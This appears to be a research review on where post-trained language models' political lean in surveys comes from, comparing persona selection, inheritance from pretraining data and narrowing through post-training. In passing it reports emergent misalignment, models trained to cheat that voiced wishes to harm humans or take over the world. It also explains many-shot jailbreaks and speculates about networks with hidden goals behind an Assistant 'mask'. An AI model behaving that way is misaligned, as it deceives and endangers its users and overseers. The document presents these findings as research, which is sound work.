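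He also describes a messier case with real text. Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found one unit in it that tracked whether the reviewer liked the product. The unit predicted positive and negative ratings with 92% accuracy, although the training text contained no star ratings. Forcing its value up or down made the network generate favourable or hostile reviews. Liking or disliking a product is a much simpler attitude than a set of political opinions.

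An AI assistant is an odd character to simulate, because at first there was almost no text by or about one. This is the central point of *the void* (nostalgebraist, 2025), an essay on where assistants get their traits. According to the summary in *Jan's Shortform*, the early assistant was badly underspecified, and its traits were filled in as text about AI assistants entered the training data of later models.

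Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) developed these ideas into a more definite account in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they claim no originality for it. All three work at Anthropic, and many of their examples come from its Claude models. They start with the base model, which can already act as a crude assistant by continuing a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant". After pretraining alone, that Assistant might be helpful, rude or manipulative. On their account, post-training shifts probability between these possibilities, and the resulting Assistant's traits largely determine how the product behaves. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter statement of the same account, describes post-training as refining this character "but not fundamentally changing its nature".

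### Training examples as evidence about a speaker

Post-training involves very few examples about gun laws, so the view requires a mechanism by which training on other topics changes a model's answers about them. Marks and colleagues propose that each training example works as evidence about the speaker. Training on a patient, accurate reply to a tax question, for example, raises the probability of the kinds of speaker who would write it. Anything else those speakers have in common also becomes more likely.

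The table works this through with invented figures for three kinds of speaker.

| Speaker | Share before training | Chance of writing the patient reply | Share after one example | Share after five | Supports stricter gun laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful professional | 10% | 0.60 | 29% | 98% | 75% |
| Casual poster | 60% | 0.20 | 57% | 2% | 55% |
| Provocateur | 30% | 0.10 | 14% | 0% | 30% |

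Each new share is the old share multiplied by the chance of writing the reply, then rescaled so that the column sums to 100%. Before training, the model's support for stricter gun laws is the weighted average of the last column, just under 50%. Support rises to 57% after one example and about 75% after five, although none of the examples mentioned guns. If all three kinds of speaker had given the same answer on guns, the training would not have changed that answer.

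Real training only approximates Bayesian updating. The match is exact in one idealised case, reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The optimal model then gives each response y a probability proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where p is the base model's probability, r the reward and β the weight of the penalty. This is Bayes' rule with the exponential term as the strength of the evidence, and a small β amounts to counting the same evidence many times. But p(y) is the probability of a response, so the formula holds whether or not there is a speaker behind the response. Marks and colleagues consider the strict view that all fine-tuning is updating of this kind, and think it is probably too strong for the evidence.

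Their main evidence is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. Training a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests also led it to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world. Anthropic saw much the same after training Claude to cheat on coding tasks. When the training prompts explicitly asked for the cheating, the broader misbehaviour disappeared. The trained behaviour was essentially the same in both cases, but cheating is much stronger evidence of a speaker's character when nobody asked for it.

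Other results fit the same explanation. A model trained to use archaic bird names began answering unrelated questions as if it were the nineteenth century. For example, it said there were 38 US states. Wang and colleagues found an internal feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment and was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text.

One critic of the persona selection model objected that it could have explained the opposite results equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless, not malicious, so a model that learned to write it and stayed friendly would also have seemed to confirm the theory. The reply was that the training examples add security holes for no apparent reason, which carelessness doesn't explain well, and that the theory only requires malice to become more common. Malice does remain rare in these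 models. The critic found the bird names result harder to dismiss. The objection still has force for opinion surveys, where it is less obvious in advance which opinions a helpful speaker should have.

### From a character to a survey result

The argument from this account to a common lean has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a base model answers a bare survey question, its answer averages over the many people who might have written the next letter.
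2. Post-training concentrates that average on one speaker, the Assistant.
3. A speaker's traits and opinions are correlated with one another.
4. So a post-trained model's answers should depart from the population's in a patterned way.

Marks and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. The last step is an inference from the persona selection model, which does not cover deviations from survey answers. That inference could be wrong even if the model describes assistants well.

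Base models fit the first premise only loosely. Averaging over the same pool of writers for every question could produce a lean, so the deviations would be scattered only if the pool changed from question to question. Such changes are plausible, because a page about gun laws attracts different writers from a page about nurses' pay, and a small change in wording can suggest a different kind of page. They would also explain why the lean of the base models in Faulborn and colleagues' study depended on the prefix. But when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues randomized the order of the options, base models' answers were spread almost evenly across them, and those answers probably don't represent anyone's opinions.

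Surveys usually put each question in a fresh prompt, which gives a base model almost nothing to identify the speaker by. A better test, suggested by Andreas's encyclopedia, would be to put forty questions in one document and leave each sampled answer in place before the next question. If the base model simulates authors, it should settle on one after a few answers and stay fairly consistent, and a second run might settle on someone quite different. If its answers were just as scattered within a document as across separate prompts, that would be evidence against the first premise.

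As for the second premise, post-training may leave a mixture of characters. Marks and colleagues say that it produces a distribution over possible Assistants, which the text of a conversation can shift further. They explain many-shot jailbreaks as prompts with so many dialogues in which the Assistant grants harmful requests that they are overwhelming evidence for an Assistant that grants all requests.

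They also describe how a model could switch characters by topic. Suppose a base model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, who knows nothing after 2020, and a developer trains it to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could answer as Bob on the Olympics and as Alice on everything else, in which case neither character is lying. Opinions could work the same way, with one character answering on policing and another on healthcare. Claude 4.6 Sonnet's mix of conservative answers on guns and liberal ones on healthcare could come from two characters or from one with mixed views, and questionnaire answers alone can't show which.

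The third premise is true of people, but more weakly than the argument needs. Replacing the public's average with one randomly chosen voter would make the deviations larger on almost every question, because a person is for or against a policy on which the public is divided. But those deviations would show little common lean, because ideology explains little of the variation in ordinary Americans' answers, as Lauderdale and colleagues found. It explains far more among state legislators, so the Assistant's opinions would need to be organised more like a legislator's than a voter's to have a clear common lean. This is possible, since characters in text may be more stereotyped than real people. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that their simulated employees' attitudes fitted together better than those of real employees, which suggests that they may be.

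Training can also leave a character's opinions undetermined. Suppose the careful professionals in the table are two groups, three quarters who always support stricter gun laws and a quarter who never do, and both write equally patient replies about tax. Training on such replies can't change the ratio of the two groups, because the replies fit both equally well. The model would still put about 75% probability on supporting stricter gun laws, however long it was trained. If the probability rose to 99%, the patient replies could not explain the extra certainty.

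In a comment on the essay, nostalgebraist wrote that most notable qualities of existing assistants were either chosen by people early on or arose when models filled in details nobody had specified. Opinions on gun laws presumably belong in the second category. Another commenter thought this might affect Claude less, because Anthropic trains it to match a detailed written description of a character, while the usual target is little more than "helpful, honest and harmless". The same commenter proposed training a model to be consistent with everything Abraham Lincoln wrote, to see how a character with known coherence behaves. A survey version of this experiment would test the third premise directly by training a model on half of Lincoln's subjects and checking whether its opinions on the other half match his.

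Even if all three premises hold, they don't determine which way the Assistant leans or how far. The Assistant could be a moderate whose opinions are close to the public's. It could also be a professional who avoids giving political opinions at work, in which case a multiple-choice survey that requires an answer would record opinions it would not normally give.

### How complete the account is

Anthropic is confident that persona selection is an important part of how current assistants behave, but less sure whether post-training also gives a model goals that belong to no character, or whether longer post-training might make future models less like characters. Marks and colleagues describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals of its own. At the other, it has alien goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. In between,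 it might have a simple mechanism that picks whichever character keeps the user engaged, even if no character has engagement as a goal. They don't think current evidence settles the matter. They had not found the account any less useful during 2025, when developers substantially increased post-training, but they describe this as an intuition, not a measurement.

Some of the behaviour Marks and colleagues discuss doesn't look like a character's. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out that it did, answered that this was incorrect, and then corrected itself. They attribute this to a strong bias towards answering "no" to yes-or-no questions about basic arithmetic. Their best guess is that the model is trying to portray a consistent Assistant and failing, like an actor with contradictory stage directions. That may be right, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and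 strange behaviour counts as a poor portrayal, very little could count against it. The bias also matters for surveys, because a habit of saying "no" would shift a model's answers across a whole questionnaire without reflecting an opinion, much like the agree bias that Dorner and colleagues found.

Post-trained models can also stop behaving like the Assistant when the chat format is missing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the bare text "Please write me a poem about cats", and it continued the text as if it were metadata in a programming notebook. In their experience, post-trained models continue ordinary text very much as base models do. They count this as evidence against the idea that the whole network has acquired goals, because outside chat the network shows no more sign of goals than a base model does.

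This view also affects how much we can learn from a survey. Santurkar and colleagues' format, a plain document ending in "Answer:", may not call up the Assistant at all, so the Assistant might have a lean that the survey misses. However, the Assistant can still influence text outside its own replies. When given the opening of a list of instructions for making anthrax, with no chat formatting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 always changed the subject. In another experiment, it favoured tasks the Assistant prefers when predicting a user's coin flip.

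### What the view predicts

Applied to surveys, the view makes four predictions:

- The lean should be stable when a researcher rewords the questions, reorders the options or reverses the statements, because the same character is answering each time.
- It should appear on topics that post-training never touched, as long as the kinds of speaker that training favours differ from other people on those topics.
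- It should be weaker outside the assistant's role, for example in plain documents or in the voices of other characters.
- It should be movable as a block. Training that makes a different sort of speaker more likely should shift many opinions together, including ones that the new training data never mention.

The first two predictions don't distinguish this view from the inheritance view very well, because a lean that came from the pretraining text could also be stable and cover untrained topics, though the base model would then have it too. The third distinguishes them better. But Marks and colleagues allow for the Assistant's traits to leak into other text, so a lean that was equally strong everywhere would show more leakage than they expect without refuting their account.

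The fourth is the most demanding. Marks and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues, who found internal directions for traits such as sycophancy, which both prompts and training data can strengthen or weaken. This suggests that a trait can change as a unit, but the finding doesn't cover opinions on issues such as healthcare. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on writing about cooking and car repairs by a group of people whose survey answers are known, and to predict from those answers which of the model's political answers should change and in which direction.

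The persona view can explain why fine-tuning on neutral text shifted political scores in Kamal and colleagues' study, because neutral text also comes from a certain kind of person. But fine-tuning that merely disturbed the model would shift the scores too. The two explanations can be separated only by correctly predicting in advance which opinions will move together and in what direction.

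## The view that the lean is already in the base model

Web text has a political slant, and a model trained to predict it will probably absorb some of that slant. On the inheritance view, the base model therefore already has the lean, but it answers questions so erratically that a survey can hardly detect it. Post-training teaches the model to answer more consistently, which makes the lean visible.

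A toy calculation shows how post-training could make a lean already in the base model easier to see. Take questions on which the public divides evenly and 70% of the relevant web text is on the liberal side. Suppose a model follows the text's 70/30 split a fraction w of the time and otherwise picks one of the two options at random. It gives the liberal answer with probability 0.5 + 0.2w. A base model with w = 0.2 gives it 54% of the time, and a post-trained model with w = 0.9 gives it 68% of the time. The deviation from public opinion grows from 4 to 18 percentage points, although both models learned the same lean from the text. If wording and option order also shift the probability of each answer by about 10 points, they will often hide the base model's deviation on a single question but not the post-trained model's.

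Post-training could also strengthen the lean by sharpening the model's probabilities. For example, if a base model reproduces a 70/30 split in its training text, squaring those probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 would give a split of about 84/16.

### The slant of the training text

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* covers four pretraining datasets and OLMo 3's post-training data. Its classifier labelled a sample of documents from each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

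| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, main pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3, post-training | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| DPO data | OLMo 3, post-training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

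The classifier may have understated the imbalance, because it recognised only 59% of left-leaning articles in a news test set, compared with 75% of right-leaning articles. The ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning text are much higher in the post-training data, but mainly because those datasets contain so little right-leaning text. The left-leaning share of all documents exceeds the right-leaning share by 1.9 percentage points in the SFT data and by 1.7 in Dolma 3, a dataset over a thousand times larger.

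The same study compared the datasets with the models on eight policy issues, such as migration and the welfare state. A dataset's stance on an issue is (S − O)/(S + O), where S is the number of documents that support the policy and O is the number that oppose it. For example, 60 supporting documents and 20 opposing ones give +0.5. The models responded to 239 statements from European voting-advice questionnaires. Each statement had 72 versions, and each model answered every version 30 times. Averaging over the versions should remove most of the noise from wording.

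On all eight issues, the OLMo 3 base model leaned the same way as its post-trained versions, although on two its stance was too weak to be statistically significant. The base model's stances correlated with those of Dolma 3 at 0.92, and the SFT model's stances correlated with those of the SFT data at 0.96. These results are probably the most direct evidence for the inheritance view, because they come from comparing a base model's averaged answers with those of its own post-trained versions.

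Each correlation rests on only eight points, so it is weaker evidence than it appears. All six datasets lean the same way on every issue, and the four pretraining datasets have an average correlation of 0.96 with one another. A model would therefore match almost any of them, including ones it had never seen, so the correlations can't establish whether OLMo 3's final lean came from pretraining or from SFT. The stances also measure distance from neutral, not from human opinion.

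In *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?*, Xu, Santosh and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed comparison that included people. They used 32 questions about US Supreme Court cases, each answered by at least 1,500 Americans. For each case, they searched public pretraining datasets by keyword and had a language model rate how far each document supported the Court's decision. Two post-trained OLMo models had correlations of 0.57 and 0.63 with Dolma, their pretraining dataset, and no significant correlation with the survey respondents' answers.

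GPT-4o also matched Dolma and two other public datasets better than it did the human groups, even though OpenAI has not disclosed its training data. A match with a dataset may therefore reflect a slant common to most web text. Unlike the OLMo 3 study, Xu and colleagues found no significant correlation with post-training data, perhaps because some differences appear on specific court cases but not on broad issues. They tested no base models, so their results don't show when the lean appeared.

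### Steering base models towards the Assistant

The Assistant's character, and not just its opinions, might predate post-training. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that character in the activations of three post-trained models, meaning the numbers that a network computes internally as it processes text. Their method had three steps:

1. They told each model to play 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost. With five different instructions and 240 questions, each role produced 1,200 answers.
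2. They discarded the answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and averaged its activations over the rest to get one vector (a list of numbers) per role.
3. They averaged the activations in the same way while the model answered as itself, then subtracted the mean of the roles it had played fully.

Lu and colleagues call the result the Assistant Axis. It points from the average character towards the default Assistant, and closely resembles the main direction along which the roles differ, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. Steering a model means adding a multiple of this direction to its activations as it writes. When Lu and colleagues steered the post-trained models away from the Assistant, the models more often claimed to be someone or something else. For example, Qwen claimed in one answer to have been born in São Paulo.

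Lu and colleagues then used the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the base versions. Because base models don't reliably follow instructions, they gave the models openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions of each at every steering strength. Steering towards the Assistant made both models more likely to continue as therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals, and less likely to describe a religious purpose. Their self-descriptions included more agreeable traits, such as friendliness or kindness. Gemma's self-descriptions also became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama's became less open to experience.

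The direction that represents the Assistant in the post-trained model already represents something like a helpful human professional in the base model. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training added other associations, such as being an AI.

This is evidence that the Assistant inherited some of its character from the base model, but it fits the persona view equally well, because that view also places the characters in the base model. Also, steering shows only what a base model writes when researchers push it in a certain direction, not what it writes by default.

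Lu and colleagues also report that the main differences between roles were nearly identical in the base and post-trained versions of Gemma. But they measured the differences in the base model by running it on role-play answers that the post-trained model had written. A good text predictor has to distinguish a pirate's answer from a consultant's, even if it would have written neither.

The base-model test didn't cover opinions. A follow-up could give base Gemma an opinion survey while steering it towards the Assistant. If its answers moved towards those of post-trained Gemma, the helpful professionals already in the base model would account for at least part of the lean. If the model only became friendlier, the lean would need another explanation.

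*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that base models already have separate internal directions for five kinds of moral concern, and that post-training alters them. This doesn't establish that base models share those concerns, since predicting the writing of people who despise loyalty also requires a representation of it.

### Crossing base models with tuning data

If pretraining determines a model's biases, two base models should still differ in those biases after identical post-training. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested this in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* with 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, Tulu-2 and Flan, with three training runs per combination to allow for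 randomness.

The base model mattered more to a model's biases than the tuning dataset did. The average distance between two models' sets of bias scores was 1.18 if they had the same base and 1.33 if they didn't. When Itzhak and colleagues grouped the models by tuning data instead, the average was 1.24 for models with the same data and 1.28 for models with different data. They found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned. Still, models with the same base were almost as far apart as models with different ones. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture and size, so the effect of the base may not come from its pretraining text.

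The scores of the original models before and after fine-tuning are harder to reconcile with the inheritance view. The scores range from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, and the certainty effect is an excessive preference for sure outcomes.

| Bias | OLMo base | OLMo tuned | T5 base | T5 tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
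| Certainty effect | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

Only one of the six base scores, T5's certainty effect, differed significantly from zero. On valid arguments, both base scores had the opposite sign to the tuned ones. So knowing which base model a tuned model came from helped to predict its biases, but the base model's own scores on these three biases mostly didn't. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining leaves a latent bias, which fine-tuning brings out. That may be true, but a latent bias is different from a lean hidden by noise, which would show up if you averaged many answers from the base model. Averaging might never reveal a disposition that appears only after further training.

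Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found differences that were measurable before post-training. A reward model scores responses during RLHF, and developers usually build it from a language model. Christian and colleagues had ten reward models score single words as answers to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. In one pair that a single developer had trained on the same preference data, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest. Small Llama and Gemma base models differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to such words.

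The researchers then trained their own reward models on identical data. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the Llama and Gemma versions narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped closing. In another set of runs, around 100,000 comparisons largely removed it, but a similar gap between Qwen and the other two families persisted. These reward models started from post-trained versions of Llama and Gemma, so some of the difference could have come from Meta's and Google's post-training. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a model of polite speech and also found that the choice of base model had more persistent effects than the feedback dataset or the training method.

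A reward model that inherits a political preference from pretraining could strengthen a lean even if the preference data had no political content. Under the idealised formula for RLHF, the odds between a liberal and a conservative answer stay the same if the reward model scores them equally. But if the reward model has a slight liberal preference from pretraining, enough to triple the odds, a model that starts at 55/45 in favour of the liberal answer would end at about 79/21.

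None of these comparisons can detect a lean that all base models share. If web text gave Llama, Gemma and OLMo the same liberal slant, swapping one base for another would not change the lean, even if pretraining had caused all of it. The experiments help explain why models differ, but the lean that post-trained models supposedly share could have a different origin.

### Opinions during post-training

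In *Value Drifts* (2025), Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues tracked models' stances throughout post-training. They trained four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, or Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses. At regular intervals they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, and GPT-4o classified the written answers as supportive, neutral or opposed.

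The dataset made a large difference. Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and almost all of that increase came in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca hardly changed that probability but raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Each shift was toward the most common stance in the training data, since 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive.

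These results count against the inheritance view, because the same base model acquired different stances from data that nobody designed to teach opinions. However, a neutral answer may only mean that the model has become less likely to take a side. Alpaca gave supportive answers across topics, which could reflect a general tendency to agree rather than a move to the left.

Preference training on standard datasets then had a smaller effect. Bhatia and colleagues call it minimal, though on climate change the probability of support rose by 0.20 with PPO, a common RLHF algorithm, and by 0.27 with a newer method. They attribute the small effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses seldom differ in stance. When they built pairs that did differ, DPO strongly increased the model's support for immigration if the preferred responses supported it, but moved the model only partway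 towards opposition if they opposed it. PPO hardly changed the model's stance in either direction.

Post-training can also weaken values that a model acquired earlier. In *Helpfulness Hurts*, Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) instilled compassion for animals in models during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. They then post-trained some models on coding and others on helpfulness. The coding models scored higher for compassion, by 32 percentage points on English test questions and 26 points in other languages, although all the post-training data were in English. This is a problem for the view that assistants simply inherit their lean from the base model, because nearly every assistant gets helpfulness training.

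Bhatia and colleagues' results don't necessarily conflict with those of Itzhak and colleagues. Tuning data might set a model's general lean across all questions, while the base model determines on which questions it consistently departs from that lean. This would be nearly the opposite of the inheritance view, because the common lean would come from post-training. Testing it would require surveying the opinions of models made by training each of several base models on each of several tuning datasets.

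Surveying a model at intervals during pretraining would also help show whether a lean forms as the model trains on slanted text. Bhatia and colleagues' study can't show this because it starts from finished base models. The developers of Pythia and OLMo have released versions from partway through pretraining, which makes such a survey possible.

### Base models that have read chatbots

A base model has not been trained as an assistant, but its pretraining data may contain a great deal of text written by assistants. People have been posting ChatGPT's answers online since its release in November 2022, and later web crawls collect them. Many developers also finish pretraining with a smaller, more selective dataset, such as Dolmino 3 for OLMo 3, and some of these datasets include instruction-style questions and answers.

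A recent base model could therefore have learned its lean from earlier assistants during pretraining. The lean might still have originated when another developer's post-training selected a character. Finding that OLMo 3's base model leans the same way as its post-trained versions doesn't rule this out.

Older models avoid the problem of assistant text in pretraining data. Pythia was trained on the Pile, which dates from 2020 and has the highest ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents of the four pretraining datasets in the table. Yet Pythia had no significant stance on four of the eight policy issues and slightly favoured restricting migration. The correlation between its stances and those of the Pile was 0.66, which was not significant. These results would be expected if much of the lean in newer base models came from assistant text. But Pythia also gave many invalid answers, which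 may have hidden whatever lean it had.

A fair test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one on the full text and one on the text without chatbot output. Surveying a single model before and after the last stage of pretraining would take much less compute, but it would only measure the effect of data added at that stage.

### Predicting the post-trained lean from the base model

If a post-trained model inherits its lean from its base model, the direction of the base model's deviations from human opinion should predict the direction of the post-trained model's, once noise is averaged out. The persona view doesn't require this, because post-training might select a speaker whose opinions differ from the average writer's.

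The averaging is essential. Noise reduces a correlation according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of base × reliability of post-trained),

where a model's reliability is the correlation between its deviations under two different wordings. Suppose the reliabilities are 0.25 for the base model and 0.81 for the post-trained one. A true correlation of 0.90 would then appear as only 0.41. Averaging the base model's answers over 12 wordings would raise its reliability to 0.80 and the observed correlation to 0.72.

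Averaging doesn't correct a base model's tendency to give nearly even answers. In the toy calculation, if 80% of the public and 90% of the text are on the liberal side of a question, the base model gives the liberal answer 58% of the time and the post-trained model 86%. They therefore deviate from the public in opposite directions, by −0.22 and +0.06, even though both learned from the same text. Researchers could avoid this by using questions on which the public divides about evenly. This would also prevent a correlation created by subtracting the same human figures from both models' answers, because those figures would barely vary from question to question.

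Existing results are mixed. OLMo 3 fits the prediction on eight broad issues, but the base models in Faulborn and colleagues' study scored around zero overall, even when averaged over 30 variants of each statement. Averaging should have revealed a strong lean beneath the noise, but poor answers could have hidden a weak one.

The persona view could still be true if the prediction succeeded, because the selected speaker might happen to share the typical writer's opinions. A failed prediction would be more informative. If a base model's averaged deviations were reliable but unrelated to those of its post-trained version, the inheritance view could hold only if the base model had a latent bias of the kind that Itzhak and colleagues propose. Researchers could test for such a bias by giving several base models the same post-training and checking whether the lean on survey questions still depended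 on the base model.

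## The view that post-training narrows answers without creating a character

If one response scores slightly better than the alternatives, training that rewards high scores will keep making it more probable. On the narrowing view, this happens on every kind of question, including those that don't involve a character's values, such as which number to pick or how to lay out a database query. A post-trained model that keeps giving the same answer about guns or healthcare would then be doing so for the same reason that it keeps picking the same number.

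### How slight preferences become near-certain answers

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains the model on one response per request. As Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) point out in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, a model that fit these data perfectly would give that response a probability of one. Any split in how people would have answered is lost, because the data contain only one of their answers.

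Reward training can also turn a near tie among raters into a lopsided split in the model's answers. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. A standard reward model scores A higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Under the idealised formula for RLHF, training then multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(0.20/β), where β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the base model. A model that started at 50/50 ends at about 88/12 with β = 0.1, and at about 98/2 with β = 0.05.

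Some rater preferences apply to nearly any subject. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, report that raters favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. Familiar text is roughly what a base model already gives a high probability. If the reward for a response with base probability p includes a bonus of α × ln p, and the responses are otherwise equally good, each response ends up with a probability proportional to

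p × exp(α ln p / β) = p^(1 + α/β).

This is sharpening, and with α = 0.2 and β = 0.1 the power is 3. An α of 0.2 is a weak preference. If the base model gives one response twice the probability of another, raters would choose the likelier one only about 53% of the time. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help, because even a perfectly estimated reward can preserve the bias (*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026).

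### When sharpening produces a lean

Suppose 60% of the public chooses A on a two-option question, and a base model matches the public exactly. Cubing 0.60 and 0.40 gives 0.216 and 0.064, and dividing each by their sum gives about 0.77 and 0.23. The model then deviates from the public by 0.17, towards the majority answer. Over ten such questions, the combined result depends on which side the majority takes on each.

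| Liberal majorities | Conservative majorities | Mean deviation | Common share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0 | +0.17 | 1 |

In the bottom row, sharpening alone produces a perfect common lean. The model's most common answer is also the public's on all ten questions, so it would be odd to say the model has opinions of its own.

The deviation also depends on the size of the majority. Cubing does not change a 50/50 split, moves a 70/30 split by 0.23, and moves a 90/10 split by only 0.10, because 90% is already close to 100%. A model that had merely sharpened the public's views would therefore deviate most on questions with moderate majorities. Turning a 60/40 split into 99/1 takes a power of about 11, so survey answers as near-certain as those of text-davinci-003 would require either very strong sharpening or another cause.

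With more than two options, sharpening can reverse the sign of a deviation. In the invented hiring example, the base model deviated by 0.10 towards "unlikely". Cubing its probabilities raises "very likely" from 30% to 41%, and the deviation becomes 0.18 towards "likely". Someone comparing averages might conclude that post-training had changed the model's opinion. Comparing the most probable options is safer, because sharpening never changes which option is most probable.

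### Picking a number

Total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities:

TV = ½ Σ |p − q|.

In the hiring example, the post-trained model differs from the respondents by 0.40, 0.07, 0.23 and 0.10 on the four options, so the distance is 0.40. The base model's distance is 0.20. Like entropy, this distance doesn't show in which direction a model differs from the respondents.

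Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, compared 15 matched pairs by asking each model for a random whole number between 1 and 30. He calculated each number's probability from the model's token probabilities, so the results contain no sampling error. He then measured the distance between these probabilities and a uniform distribution, in which every number has the same probability. With 30 numbers, the largest possible distance is 0.967.

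All 15 post-trained models were further from uniform than their base models. The table gives five of the pairs.

| Pair | Base distance | Post-trained distance | Base favourite | Post-trained favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

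Sharpening, which raises probabilities to a power above 1, would have kept each base model's favourite number, but only 3 of the 15 pairs kept it. Some of these changes are weak evidence against sharpening. Base OLMo gave its favourite a probability of 4.5%, when an even share is 3.3%, so a small change in the prompt might have been enough to replace it. Qwen3 1.7B provides stronger evidence. Sharpening always increases the favourite's share, but the probability of 17, the base version's favourite, fell from 17.8% to 0.04% after post-training. Sharpening also can't explain why 17 rose from slightly below an even share to 99.96% in Gemma 3 4B.

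Narrowing therefore involves more than sharpening. Ansari concludes that post-training creates the concentration and that the base model doesn't predict which number it will fall on. The number 17 gained probability in 10 pairs and lost it in 5. If opinion questions worked this way, post-trained models' deviations would be larger than the base models' but just as scattered, which would make it hard to explain a political lean by narrowing.

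Still, the post-trained models shared some habits. When the range was 1 to 100, the typical base model chose multiples of 10 from 10 to 90 about 92% as often as uniform random choice would, while the typical post-trained model almost never chose them. Base models chose the first and last numbers of a range about 0.3 to 0.6 times as often as the average number in between, while post-trained models practically never chose them. So post-training can push many models in the same direction even on a question that has nothing to do with values.

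The models had at most 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the results come from a single prompt. The base models were given two worked examples, while the post-trained models were given a chat prompt with the reply already started, so part of the difference between them could come from the format.

### Drawing from a stated distribution

Jang and colleagues gave models a target distribution, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and asked for one draw per call, 200 times. Averaged over five such targets, the post-trained models were farther from the target than their base models, by 0.15 for Llama 3.1, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen 2.5. The base models also did poorly, with a distance of about 0.2. On the 70/30 target, however, post-trained Llama was much closer than its base model, at 0.02 against 0.15.

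They also tested where the effect comes from:

- **Stages of post-training.** The distance for OLMo 2 rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.
- **More training of another kind.** Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as post-trained Qwen 2.5 and continues pretraining on trillions of further tokens without instruction data. Its distance was 0.168, compared with 0.203 for the base model and 0.540 for the post-trained one.
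- **Partial post-training.** They took the difference between the base and post-trained weights and added only a fraction of it to the base model. For Qwen 2.5, the distance rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125%. OLMo 2's SFT version showed a similar but smaller rise.

The last of these is the most convincing, because every version got the same prompt and only the weights changed. Mistral's developer describes the model's post-training as supervised fine-tuning without RLHF, so a reward for the best answer can't be the only cause of narrowing. Researchers disagree about which stage matters most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. In OLMo 2, the two stages reduced diversity about equally.

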